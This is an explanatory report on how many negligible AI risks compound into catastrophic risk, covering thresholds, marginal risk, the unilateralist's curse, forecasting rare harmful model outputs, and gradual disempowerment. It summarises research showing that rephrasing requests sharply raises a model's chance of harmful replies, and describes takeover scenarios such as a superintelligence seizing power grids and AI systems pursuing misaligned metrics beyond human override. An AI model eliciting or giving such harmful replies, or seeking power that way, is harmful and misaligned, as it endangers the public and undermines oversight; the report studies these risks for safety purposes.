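# When many negligible contributions add up to catastrophic AI risk

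## The problem and the terms it needs

Risk from artificial intelligence (AI) accumulates. Several companies train powerful general-purpose models, each releases new ones several times a year, and people keep using them long afterwards. A careful person might accept the low chance of disaster from any one release but not the combined chance from all of them. Regulators who set limits for radiation or for chemicals in food have dealt with this problem for decades. Philosophers discuss a similar problem when they ask why anyone should vote, or drive less, if one person's act makes so little difference.

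Suppose five developers each release four models a year for ten years, for a total of 200 releases. Each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, meaning that whether one release goes wrong does not affect the others. The chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe is then about 1.98 percent. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how many models companies will release or how dangerous a model is, and real releases would differ from one another and share many faults. The risk per release is the same size as one in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which describes a hypothetical company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help.

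Suppose a regulator permits any release whose risk is below 1 in 5,000. All 200 releases pass easily, and the total risk is still 2 percent, even though nobody has broken the rule or miscalculated. If ten developers release models at this pace instead of five, the total rises to nearly 4 percent and every release still passes, because the rule limits the risk of each release but not the number of releases.

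Two percent over a decade is about 1 in 500 a year, which is very high by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The comparison is rough because those limits apply to particular activities with their own benefits, and how much total risk from AI is acceptable is a separate question. If the public settled on 1 percent for the decade, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 1 in 20,000 for 200 releases, or 1 in 40,000 for 400. The right limit for one release therefore depends on the total number of releases, which the people deciding about that release do not control and may not know.

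### Thresholds, totals and rates

Many agencies use a de minimis line, below which they treat a risk as too small to need attention. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which the philosopher Martin Smith translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes the general form, in which officials must determine whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold, and the answer must make some difference to what they choose. For instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if it adds less than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with the highest exposure that could reasonably be expected.

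A risk too small to need attention is not necessarily acceptable, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. In *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Whipple recommends treating de minimis risks as too low a priority to regulate, which leaves open whether they are acceptable. He writes that it would hardly be comforting to learn that no single chemical in drinking water poses a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year if the water contains hundreds of such chemicals.

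A per-decision threshold is a risk limit that applies separately to each release, project or act, usually after someone has assessed the risk. In the worked case, all 200 releases would need an assessment under a de minimis line of 1 in a million, and all of them could then go ahead under a per-decision threshold of 1 in 5,000.

A cumulative threshold limits the total risk from all contributions over a stated period, such as 1 percent for all developers over ten years. It becomes a risk budget when someone treats it as an amount to divide among the contributors. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, includes such a budget within a single AI system, where datasets, hardware and models each use up part of a total allowance.

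Any threshold needs a scope, and a narrower scope needs a stricter limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined later replaced these limits, which left the permitted total about the same. If the new limit had applied to each hazard separately, the permitted total would have tripled. Likewise, the limit for a year has to be lower than the limit for a decade. People can exploit this dependence on scope through segmentation, which means splitting one undertaking into pieces that each fall below a threshold the whole would exceed.

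*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers' safety frameworks tend to determine whether individual risks are acceptable, while criteria for the aggregate are often absent or implicit. The aggregate here is the combined risk from one system, such as help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Adding up risks across companies and years is a further step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

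Total risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe happens over the stated period, counting every contributor. In the worked case, this is the 2 percent. Marginal risk is what one contribution adds compared with a stated baseline. Adler draws the underlying distinction using the example of Jim, whose chance of cancer is 0.01 if he avoids some toxin and 0.0101 if he does not, so the toxin adds 1 in 10,000. Cancelling one release out of 200 has nearly the same effect, reducing the total from 1.98 to 1.97 percent. Cancelling all 40 releases of one developer reduces it to 1.59 percent. The apparent size of a contribution therefore depends on whether one counts by release or by company.

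It depends even more on the baseline. For a danger that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the increase that AI causes. They acknowledge that it is unsettled whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, either the company's own or its competitors'. They warn that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies each adding 1 percent in a month together add 10 percent.

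The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Twenty releases a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, give a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year. The condition that none has happened yet hardly matters at this rate. At the start of a decade, the chance that the first catastrophe will come in the tenth year is 0.196 percent, slightly lower than the hazard rate because one may happen in an earlier year. The gap widens at higher rates. The same LessWrong post describes a hypothetical, badly secured laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11 percent over a year.

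Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If the catastrophe in the worked case would kill a million people, and one release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the release has an expected harm of 100 deaths, even though it will almost certainly kill nobody. People do not reliably weigh risks this way. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a farm-management game in which players could insure against several hazards with the same expected loss, $495. Only about a third of players insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, while 73 percent insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980.

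### Three kinds of negligible contribution

In the worked case, a release looks negligible because it will probably do no harm at all. People also call a contribution negligible when its effect is certain but tiny, or when the harm would have happened without it. A good reply to one of these excuses may not work against another.

A small chance is a contribution that will probably do nothing but may cause the whole catastrophe. Each of the 200 releases is one, and so is a car trip. Slovic and colleagues estimated that in the United States of the 1970s about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, which gave a chance of about 1 percent over 50 years of driving, or 40,000 trips. They described this same danger to 79 volunteers, using either the single-trip figures or the lifetime ones. Of those who saw the single-trip figures, about 10 percent (4 of 41) thought the information would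 change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of those who saw the lifetime figures expected to wear belts more. The figures may not explain the whole difference, because each group also read a short statement, one calling belts unnecessary and the other calling them important.

Expected harm is the natural tool for judging such contributions, because an act can matter even if it will probably do nothing. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) gives the example of pointing a revolver at someone and pulling the trigger, which is wrong even if only one chamber holds a bullet. It is still an open question how large the chance of making a difference is. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the worry that a shopper who knows about buffers in the supply chain might be confident that one purchase is far from the point at which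 farms change their output. That shopper's chance of making a difference would then be well below the average. The post replies that such confidence requires other people's behaviour to be predictable, which it often is not.

A small share is a contribution that is certain to add a little to a harm that many cause together, such as one household's carbon emissions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes AI disruptions that build up and gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest shock sets off a collapse. A company whose product makes it slightly harder to tell real news from fabricated news would contribute a small share by reducing society's ability to absorb that shock, even if the company ran no particular chance of ending civilization by itself.

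Philosophers disagree about whether shares and chances are really different. Some hold that one more tonne of carbon dioxide might push the atmosphere past a threshold where further harm occurs, which would turn the share into a small chance. Venkatesh reports that John Broome, reasoning this way, estimated that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm. Others doubt that a tiny enough share makes any difference to anyone, a question Derek Parfit raises with his cases of imperceptible effects.

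A harm is overdetermined when it would happen even if any one contributor held back. The contribution itself may be large. Suppose a traveller gives up a flight in a country that caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits. The airline needs fewer permits, so another firm buys them and emits what the airline would have emitted. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption, because a substitute is ready to emit instead, and he thinks earlier writers on climate ethics did not distinguish it clearly enough from tiny effects. He expects the substitution to be partial in practice, so that cutting one tonne lowers the total by less than a tonne. Where substitution is complete, holding back does not change the total, so expected harm gives no reason to do it.

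A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* gives a numerical AI example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The first one built decides the outcome, and it has a 10 percent chance of being safe enough not to kill everyone. The overall chance of disaster is 89.3 percent. With two developers, it would be 86.4 percent. The third developer therefore adds less than 3 percentage points, though acting alone it would have created a risk of 72 percent.

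This excuse has little force in the 200-release case as it stands. The risks are so small that the chance that two or more releases would each have caused a catastrophe is only about 1 in 5,000, and a developer who withdraws removes about a fifth of the total risk. The excuse has more force if a competitor responds by releasing 40 more models of its own, because the total risk then stays at 2 percent. The competitor's response turns a small chance into a case of overdetermination without any change in the models themselves.

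The definition of "catastrophe" has to cover all of these. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53 (2025), offers a legal floor of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The single-incident requirement fits a small chance of catastrophe well, but it excludes harm that builds up through many small shares, however large that harm becomes. In this report, "catastrophe" means harm from that floor up to human extinction, whether it arrives in one incident or accumulates.

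## How small chances add up over years, developers and releases

To find the chance of at least one catastrophe, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. A release that has a probability p of causing a catastrophe has a probability 1 − p of not causing one. If the risks are independent, the chance that n releases all turn out safe is the product of these numbers, and the total risk is whatever remains:

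total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The same formula works for years, developers or single uses of a model. If D developers each make R releases a year for T years, and every release carries the same risk p, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(D × R × T). Doubling the number of developers therefore raises the total risk as much as doubling the number of years.

Adding the probabilities gives a quick approximation of the total risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe. Whether or not the risks are independent, the sum is never lower than the total, because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. For the 200 releases, the sum is 2 percent and the total is 1.98 percent. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman uses this shortcut in his course handout *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) to turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year into roughly 1 percent a century, and he warns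 students that it fails for higher risks. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 100 percent over a century, but the true total is 63 percent.

| Hazard rate per year | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,931 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 693 years |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 69 years |

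The half-life is the time it takes the total chance to reach 50 percent. For a constant yearly rate r, it equals ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r), or roughly 0.69 ÷ r when r is small. If the rate is cut to a tenth, the total takes about ten times as long to reach any given level, but it still approaches 100 percent at any constant rate above zero.

### Where the simple formula fails

Releases share training methods, safety filters and software, so one flaw can make many of them fail together. Suppose half the risk from each of the 200 releases comes from a flaw common to all of them. The chance that at least one fails then drops from 1.98 percent to about 1 percent. If the common flaw accounts for all the risk, the chance is only 0.01 percent, the same as for one release. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. The average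 number of failed releases is 0.02 in every version of this example, so a common flaw makes disasters rarer but larger. If 200 failures at once do 200 times the harm of one, the average harm stays the same.

Common causes raise the risk, however, when they make safeguards fail together. Two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 100 if the same fault defeats both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for this kind of dependence when it models a biological attack as a chain of stages. Each stage's chance of success assumes that the attackers completed the earlier ones, since a team with the skill for one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. Where a stage offers several alternative routes, the paper uses the at-least-one formula, because counting a single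 route would understate the risk.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also lowers the total. A known rate of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but the total is only 43 percent, half of the 87 percent that a 2 percent rate would produce. Doubling the rate does not double the total because much of the extra risk falls in years after a first catastrophe has happened. Over a decade the effect is slight, with a total of 9.6 percent for the known rate and 9.1 percent for the uncertain one.

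In the same example, 50 years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of a 2 percent rate from 50 to 27 percent. The best estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 1 to about 0.5 percent, even though nothing had become safer.

This reduction holds only if the average rate stays the same. Someone who uses only a best guess and ignores worse possibilities will usually underestimate the total. For example, there might be a 90 percent chance that the rate is 0.1 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The likelier rate alone gives a total risk of 9.5 percent over a century, while weighting the results for both rates by their probabilities gives 18.5 percent.

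Rates can also change over time. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* includes the common warning that even a very low yearly likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, provided the likelihood is "nondecreasing". That qualification is needed because, if the rate falls fast enough, there is a chance that the catastrophe never happens. This is true when the yearly rates add up to a finite sum over the whole future and no single year's rate is 100 percent. For example, if the rate starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years, the total chance of catastrophe never rises much above 50 percent. If it halves every 10 years, the total levels off at about 14 percent.

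A rate can fall forever and still fail this test. If it is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the chance of catastrophe within the first 1,000 years is only about 7 percent. For a risk limit that covers a decade or a century, the rates in that period matter far more than their sum over unlimited time.

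The total risk can exceed the sum of the assessed risks when AI systems interact. The sum is an upper bound only if each probability describes a system as it operates among all the others, and testing a system alone leaves out those interactions. For example, one model might be able to find software weaknesses but not exploit them, while another has only the skill to exploit them. Both could pass separate tests even though they could carry out an attack together. The sum is also too low if AI agents pick up bad behaviour from one another and assessors tested them individually.

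Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their estimates of harm from cyberattacks. They add up the harm from each type of attack as if the types were separate, although stolen passwords can lead to a ransomware attack on a large company. They recommend that later models represent such links explicitly. In a later chapter on nuclear risk, Hellman points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would raise the risk of a war between the United States and Russia or China. If the regional war had a 1 percent chance each year and a 10 percent chance of spreading, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of the larger war. Analysts who studied only direct disputes between the larger powers would miss this added risk.

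### Nuclear war and the choice of a rate

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at about 1 percent a year. At that rate, a child born today would face a 57 percent risk of nuclear war over the next 85 years.

He reaches the figure by elimination in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to an official study of nuclear risk. A rate of 10 percent a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 60 years would have been less than 1 in 500. A rate of 0.1 percent seems to him too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 percent, which he treats as a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. Over 85 years, that range gives a total risk of 23 to 92 percent.

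The upper limit rests on firmer evidence than the lower one. Sixty years of peace would be very unlikely at a risk of 10 percent a year, but would have a probability of 55 percent at 1 percent a year and 94 percent at 0.1 percent a year. The record of peace therefore cannot rule out the 0.1 percent rate, and Hellman relies on judgement and the history of near misses. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with both limits. He also points out that even 0.1 percent a year would add up to almost 10 percent over a century, which he considers unacceptable.

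Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Hellman, which covered only one way for deterrence to fail, put the risk at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, or 2 to 39 percent over a century. *What Are the Odds* (2018) used Bayesian reasoning, which revises an initial probability as new evidence comes in, and found an expected probability of nuclear war above 50 percent over the historical period it studied. It describes a long-running disagreement between nuclear optimists, who think the odds are low, and pessimists, who think they are high.

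Hellman uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next crisis like the Cuban missile crisis will come, even though he thinks the worst month of that crisis in 1962 probably carried more than 10 percent of all the risk in 66 years. This simplification is sound if crises arrive independently. Suppose each year has a 2 percent chance of a crisis, and each crisis has an even chance of ending in war. The total risk over a century is 63 percent, the same as for a steady 1 percent a year. The earlier example gave 43 percent because one unknown fact fixed the rate for the whole century, whereas here the outcome of each year is independent of the others.

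### Thorstad's objection to cumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6 for this century. If every later century carried the same risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within four centuries. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that writers on the subject often confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many, and so exaggerate the value of small reductions in risk.

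Thorstad's main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10 million billion future lives. Bostrom infers that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century must be below about 2 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula yields 1.8.) The apparently tiny reduction is therefore enormous, since it requires a risk per century around 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

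Thorstad shows that if the risk per century is a constant r, lowering the risk in this century alone by an amount f adds f ÷ r centuries' worth of lives on average. With Bostrom's population and Ord's 1 in 6 as r, a reduction of 1 in 100 million adds about 60 lives rather than 100 million lives, because most of the future that Bostrom counts would probably be lost to a later catastrophe anyway.

This also explains why Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A larger r in the formula leaves less future to save. In the 2023 paper he applies the point to a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1 percent. Under the most favourable of the original estimates, the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. Including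 a 20 percent risk per century from all causes raises this to between $50 and $200, and counting only the reduction in the present century raises it to between $250 and $1,000.

The argument depends heavily on r being constant and known. Thorstad mostly sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he associates with Ord. Under this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If it does, surviving this century secures much of the long future, and Bostrom's calculation is much closer to the truth. A reader commenting on the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that Thorstad also neglects uncertainty about the model, and praises the philosopher Christian Tarsney for considering a range of values for the rate. Even a 10 percent chance that the risk in later centuries is only 1 in a million raises the value of the reduction from 60 lives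 to about a million.

Both sides accept the compounding formula, which Thorstad uses himself. His criticism is about the value of reducing a risk, and it applies most strongly to periods far longer than any regulator plans for. He also objects that people today have little control over the risk in distant centuries. That objection largely does not apply to a cumulative threshold for one decade, because those who set it can influence the risk during most of that decade.

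### When the most optimistic developer decides

More developers can mean more risk, even if their models are no more dangerous. When any one of them can act alone, a harmful release needs only one developer who wrongly thinks it safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their example is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have brought rabbits to Australia. He brought a dozen or two in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

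In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. No agent is selfish or biased towards acting, and the estimates contain independent random errors that average out to zero. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose several developers can each release a model whose true value is −1, and their errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. With two developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 29 percent. It is 49.9 percent with four, 57.8 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the developers rely on one flawed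 safety test and make the same error, the chance stays at 15.9 percent however many there are.

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces the unilateralist's curse through auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore bids lower. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution in their principle of conformity, under which agents should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the excess of harmful actions. Agents can do this by sharing information, deferring to the group, or requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead.

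In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates a release's value at above 1. The chance that any of them releases the harmful AI model then drops from 50 to 9 percent. However, a beneficial release with a true value of 1 goes ahead 94 percent of the time instead of almost always. To set this threshold correctly, each developer needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice and whether they are being equally careful.

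The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people can largely escape the unilateralist's curse by taking their situation into account. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting without society's consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The model cannot settle whether unilateral action is good on balance, because that depends on how often harmful projects arise compared with good ones that a cautious group would block. Still, each extra developer who judges independently raises the chance that a given harmful release happens.

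### Rare failures among billions of queries

A single released model also answers an enormous number of queries. If each of a million queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. Developers usually test on far fewer queries, so they may never see the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures from a small test.

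For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses can have a small probability of producing it. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability likely to occur among 10,000 or 100,000 queries. To forecast the chance of at least one failure, they draw a probability for each expected query from the test results and the extended line, then combine these probabilities with the at-least-one formula.

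The researchers tested this forecasting method on four Claude models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and they forecast the chance of at least one failure for up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

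These tests were easier than real use. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, but Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers adapt their queries to the model. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

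Failures on real user queries were harder to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from real conversations and tried to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a test set may lack a rare kind of query that triggers failures, in which case extrapolating from the other results can't reveal it. If 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users will include about 100.

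The proposed remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid of hidden traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On one small model and the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training typically cut it by a factor of about three. This is useful progress, but it is far easier to measure whether a first word is offensive than whether something contributes to a catastrophe.

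In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Ordinary rephrasing could also change the risk greatly. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it raised the same model's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent.

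Angell and colleagues measure such small probabilities by altering a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. They also accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but those queries were rephrasings of the same requests. The test did not include the unfamiliar kinds of query on which Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts failed.

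*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rarest events. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates, and they suggest that audits for catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer estimates that err on the high side. An estimate of zero is especially dangerous in the compounding formula because it stays at zero for any number of queries, whereas with a true risk of 1 in a billion per query, the chance of at least one event would reach 63 percent after a billion queries.

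## How small harms can build up to one catastrophe

Small contributions add up to an amount of damage rather than a probability of catastrophe, and the total depends on how the damage grows with the number of contributors.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 100 companies each sell a product that makes fabricated news slightly harder to spot. Each product weakens public trust by one unit, and the 100 units together do $10 billion of damage. The damage might grow in proportion, with every unit adding $100 million. There might instead be a tipping point, where the first 79 units do nothing, the 80th does all the damage and the rest add nothing. Or each unit might do more damage than the one before, because trust that is already weak is easier to weaken further. If the damage grows with the square of the number of units, one unit does $1 million of damage, two do $4 million and 100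 do $10 billion.

| How the damage grows | 1st unit adds | 80th unit adds | 100th unit adds | Total for 100 units | Total for 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Tipping point at 80 | $0 | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $0 |
| Faster with each unit | $1 million | $159 million | $199 million | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |

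With the tipping point, each of the 100 companies can truthfully say that its product made no difference, because the other 99 would have done the same damage. The harm is therefore overdetermined. Twenty companies could withdraw without any effect, but the withdrawal of a twenty-first would prevent all the damage. In practice, nobody is likely to know where the tipping point lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 products, each company's small share of the damage becomes a 1 in 100 chance of setting off all of it, which is an expected harm of $100 million.

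If the damage accelerates, any one of the 100 companies would prevent $199 million of damage by withdrawing, regardless of which came first. Adding up that amount for all 100 companies gives $19.9 billion, about twice the real damage. With the tipping point at 80, the same sum would be zero. Of these three patterns, only proportional growth makes the marginal harms add up to the total.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

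*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe and discusses both tipping points and accelerating damage. Most writing on the subject imagines a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event. A standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at taking over factories and power grids, and because these systems are connected, it can reach nearly all of them. Nothing limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the growth of a predator population.

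On the accumulative route, many AI systems first cause local problems, such as disinformation, data theft or job losses, though no single system poses an existential threat. These problems spread among closely connected parts of society and then make one another worse. For example, citizens may resist government surveillance, which leads the government to watch them more closely. As the damage mounts, society becomes less able to repair it, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

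Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

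The trigger in this story, a cyberattack that blacks out three continents, would be a catastrophe in any society. The scenario makes it plausible that accumulated damage could turn a recoverable disaster into a permanent one. It gives less support to the idea that a modest shock could bring down civilization.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the recovery that followed gives no reason to think such damage would be permanent.

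Another objection is that so many interacting effects are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that a simpler model would leave out how AI actually affects society, and that monitoring could detect warning signs. However, she acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified which signs would show that a threshold is near.

### Gradual disempowerment

Harm can also build up through decisions that benefit the people who make them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future in this way even if no AI system ever sought power.

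The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because they depend on human work and thought. People have some influence as voters and consumers, but employers also need workers, and governments need a productive population. If AI can do the work better, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that outperform human traders, and its competitors follow. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters gain power, which encourages others to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI had a much better strategy. Government officials discover that they do not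 understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. The AI systems are still following instructions, but they pursue measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people. For example, a media company's AI might make its programmes ever more addictive.

Each decision to adopt AI adds slightly to the loss of control, but the organisation making the decision sees it as a success. This makes the problem harder to regulate than pollution, where a company can usually see that its emissions do some harm. The harm from AI adoption appears only after many organisations have adopted it, and by then any one of them would lose business by reversing its decision.

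### Would people notice and respond?

Both accounts assume that societies would fail to correct the problem in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, is more optimistic. It argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that they would have powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong incentive to act. The post suggests that much of the work on this problem can therefore wait, unlike work on sudden AI takeovers, which may become apparent only when it is too late.

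Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People resist technologies that threaten them. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers have more recently gone on strike over the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI might provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development.

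The history of resistance is only partly reassuring. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also warns against survivorship bias, or drawing conclusions only from cases that turned out well, and concedes that societies may be less fortunate with AI than with earlier technologies.

Kulveit and his co-authors anticipated the objection that people would notice what was happening. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of their paper for a 2025 machine learning conference, replies that pressure on each part of society spreads to the others. It also predicts that those who resist replacing people with AI will eventually lose out to those who do not. If so, people could understand the problem and still be unable to stop it by acting alone.

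*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It suggests that forecasting from past trends or long-term studies might eventually reveal the decline, but says researchers first need a clearer definition of gradual disempowerment.

Whether small harms build up to a catastrophe depends partly on how fast society repairs them. Suppose the products that spread fabricated news add 7 units of damage a year, and society repairs 10 percent of the accumulated damage each year. The total levels off at 70 units, below the tipping point of 80. If the products add 10 units a year instead, the total passes 80 in the sixteenth year. But if the repair rate falls from 10 to 7 percent after the total has levelled off at 70, the same 7 units a year push it past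 80 in the sixth year. So the weakening of self-correction that Kasirzadeh describes could cause a collapse even if no product became more harmful.

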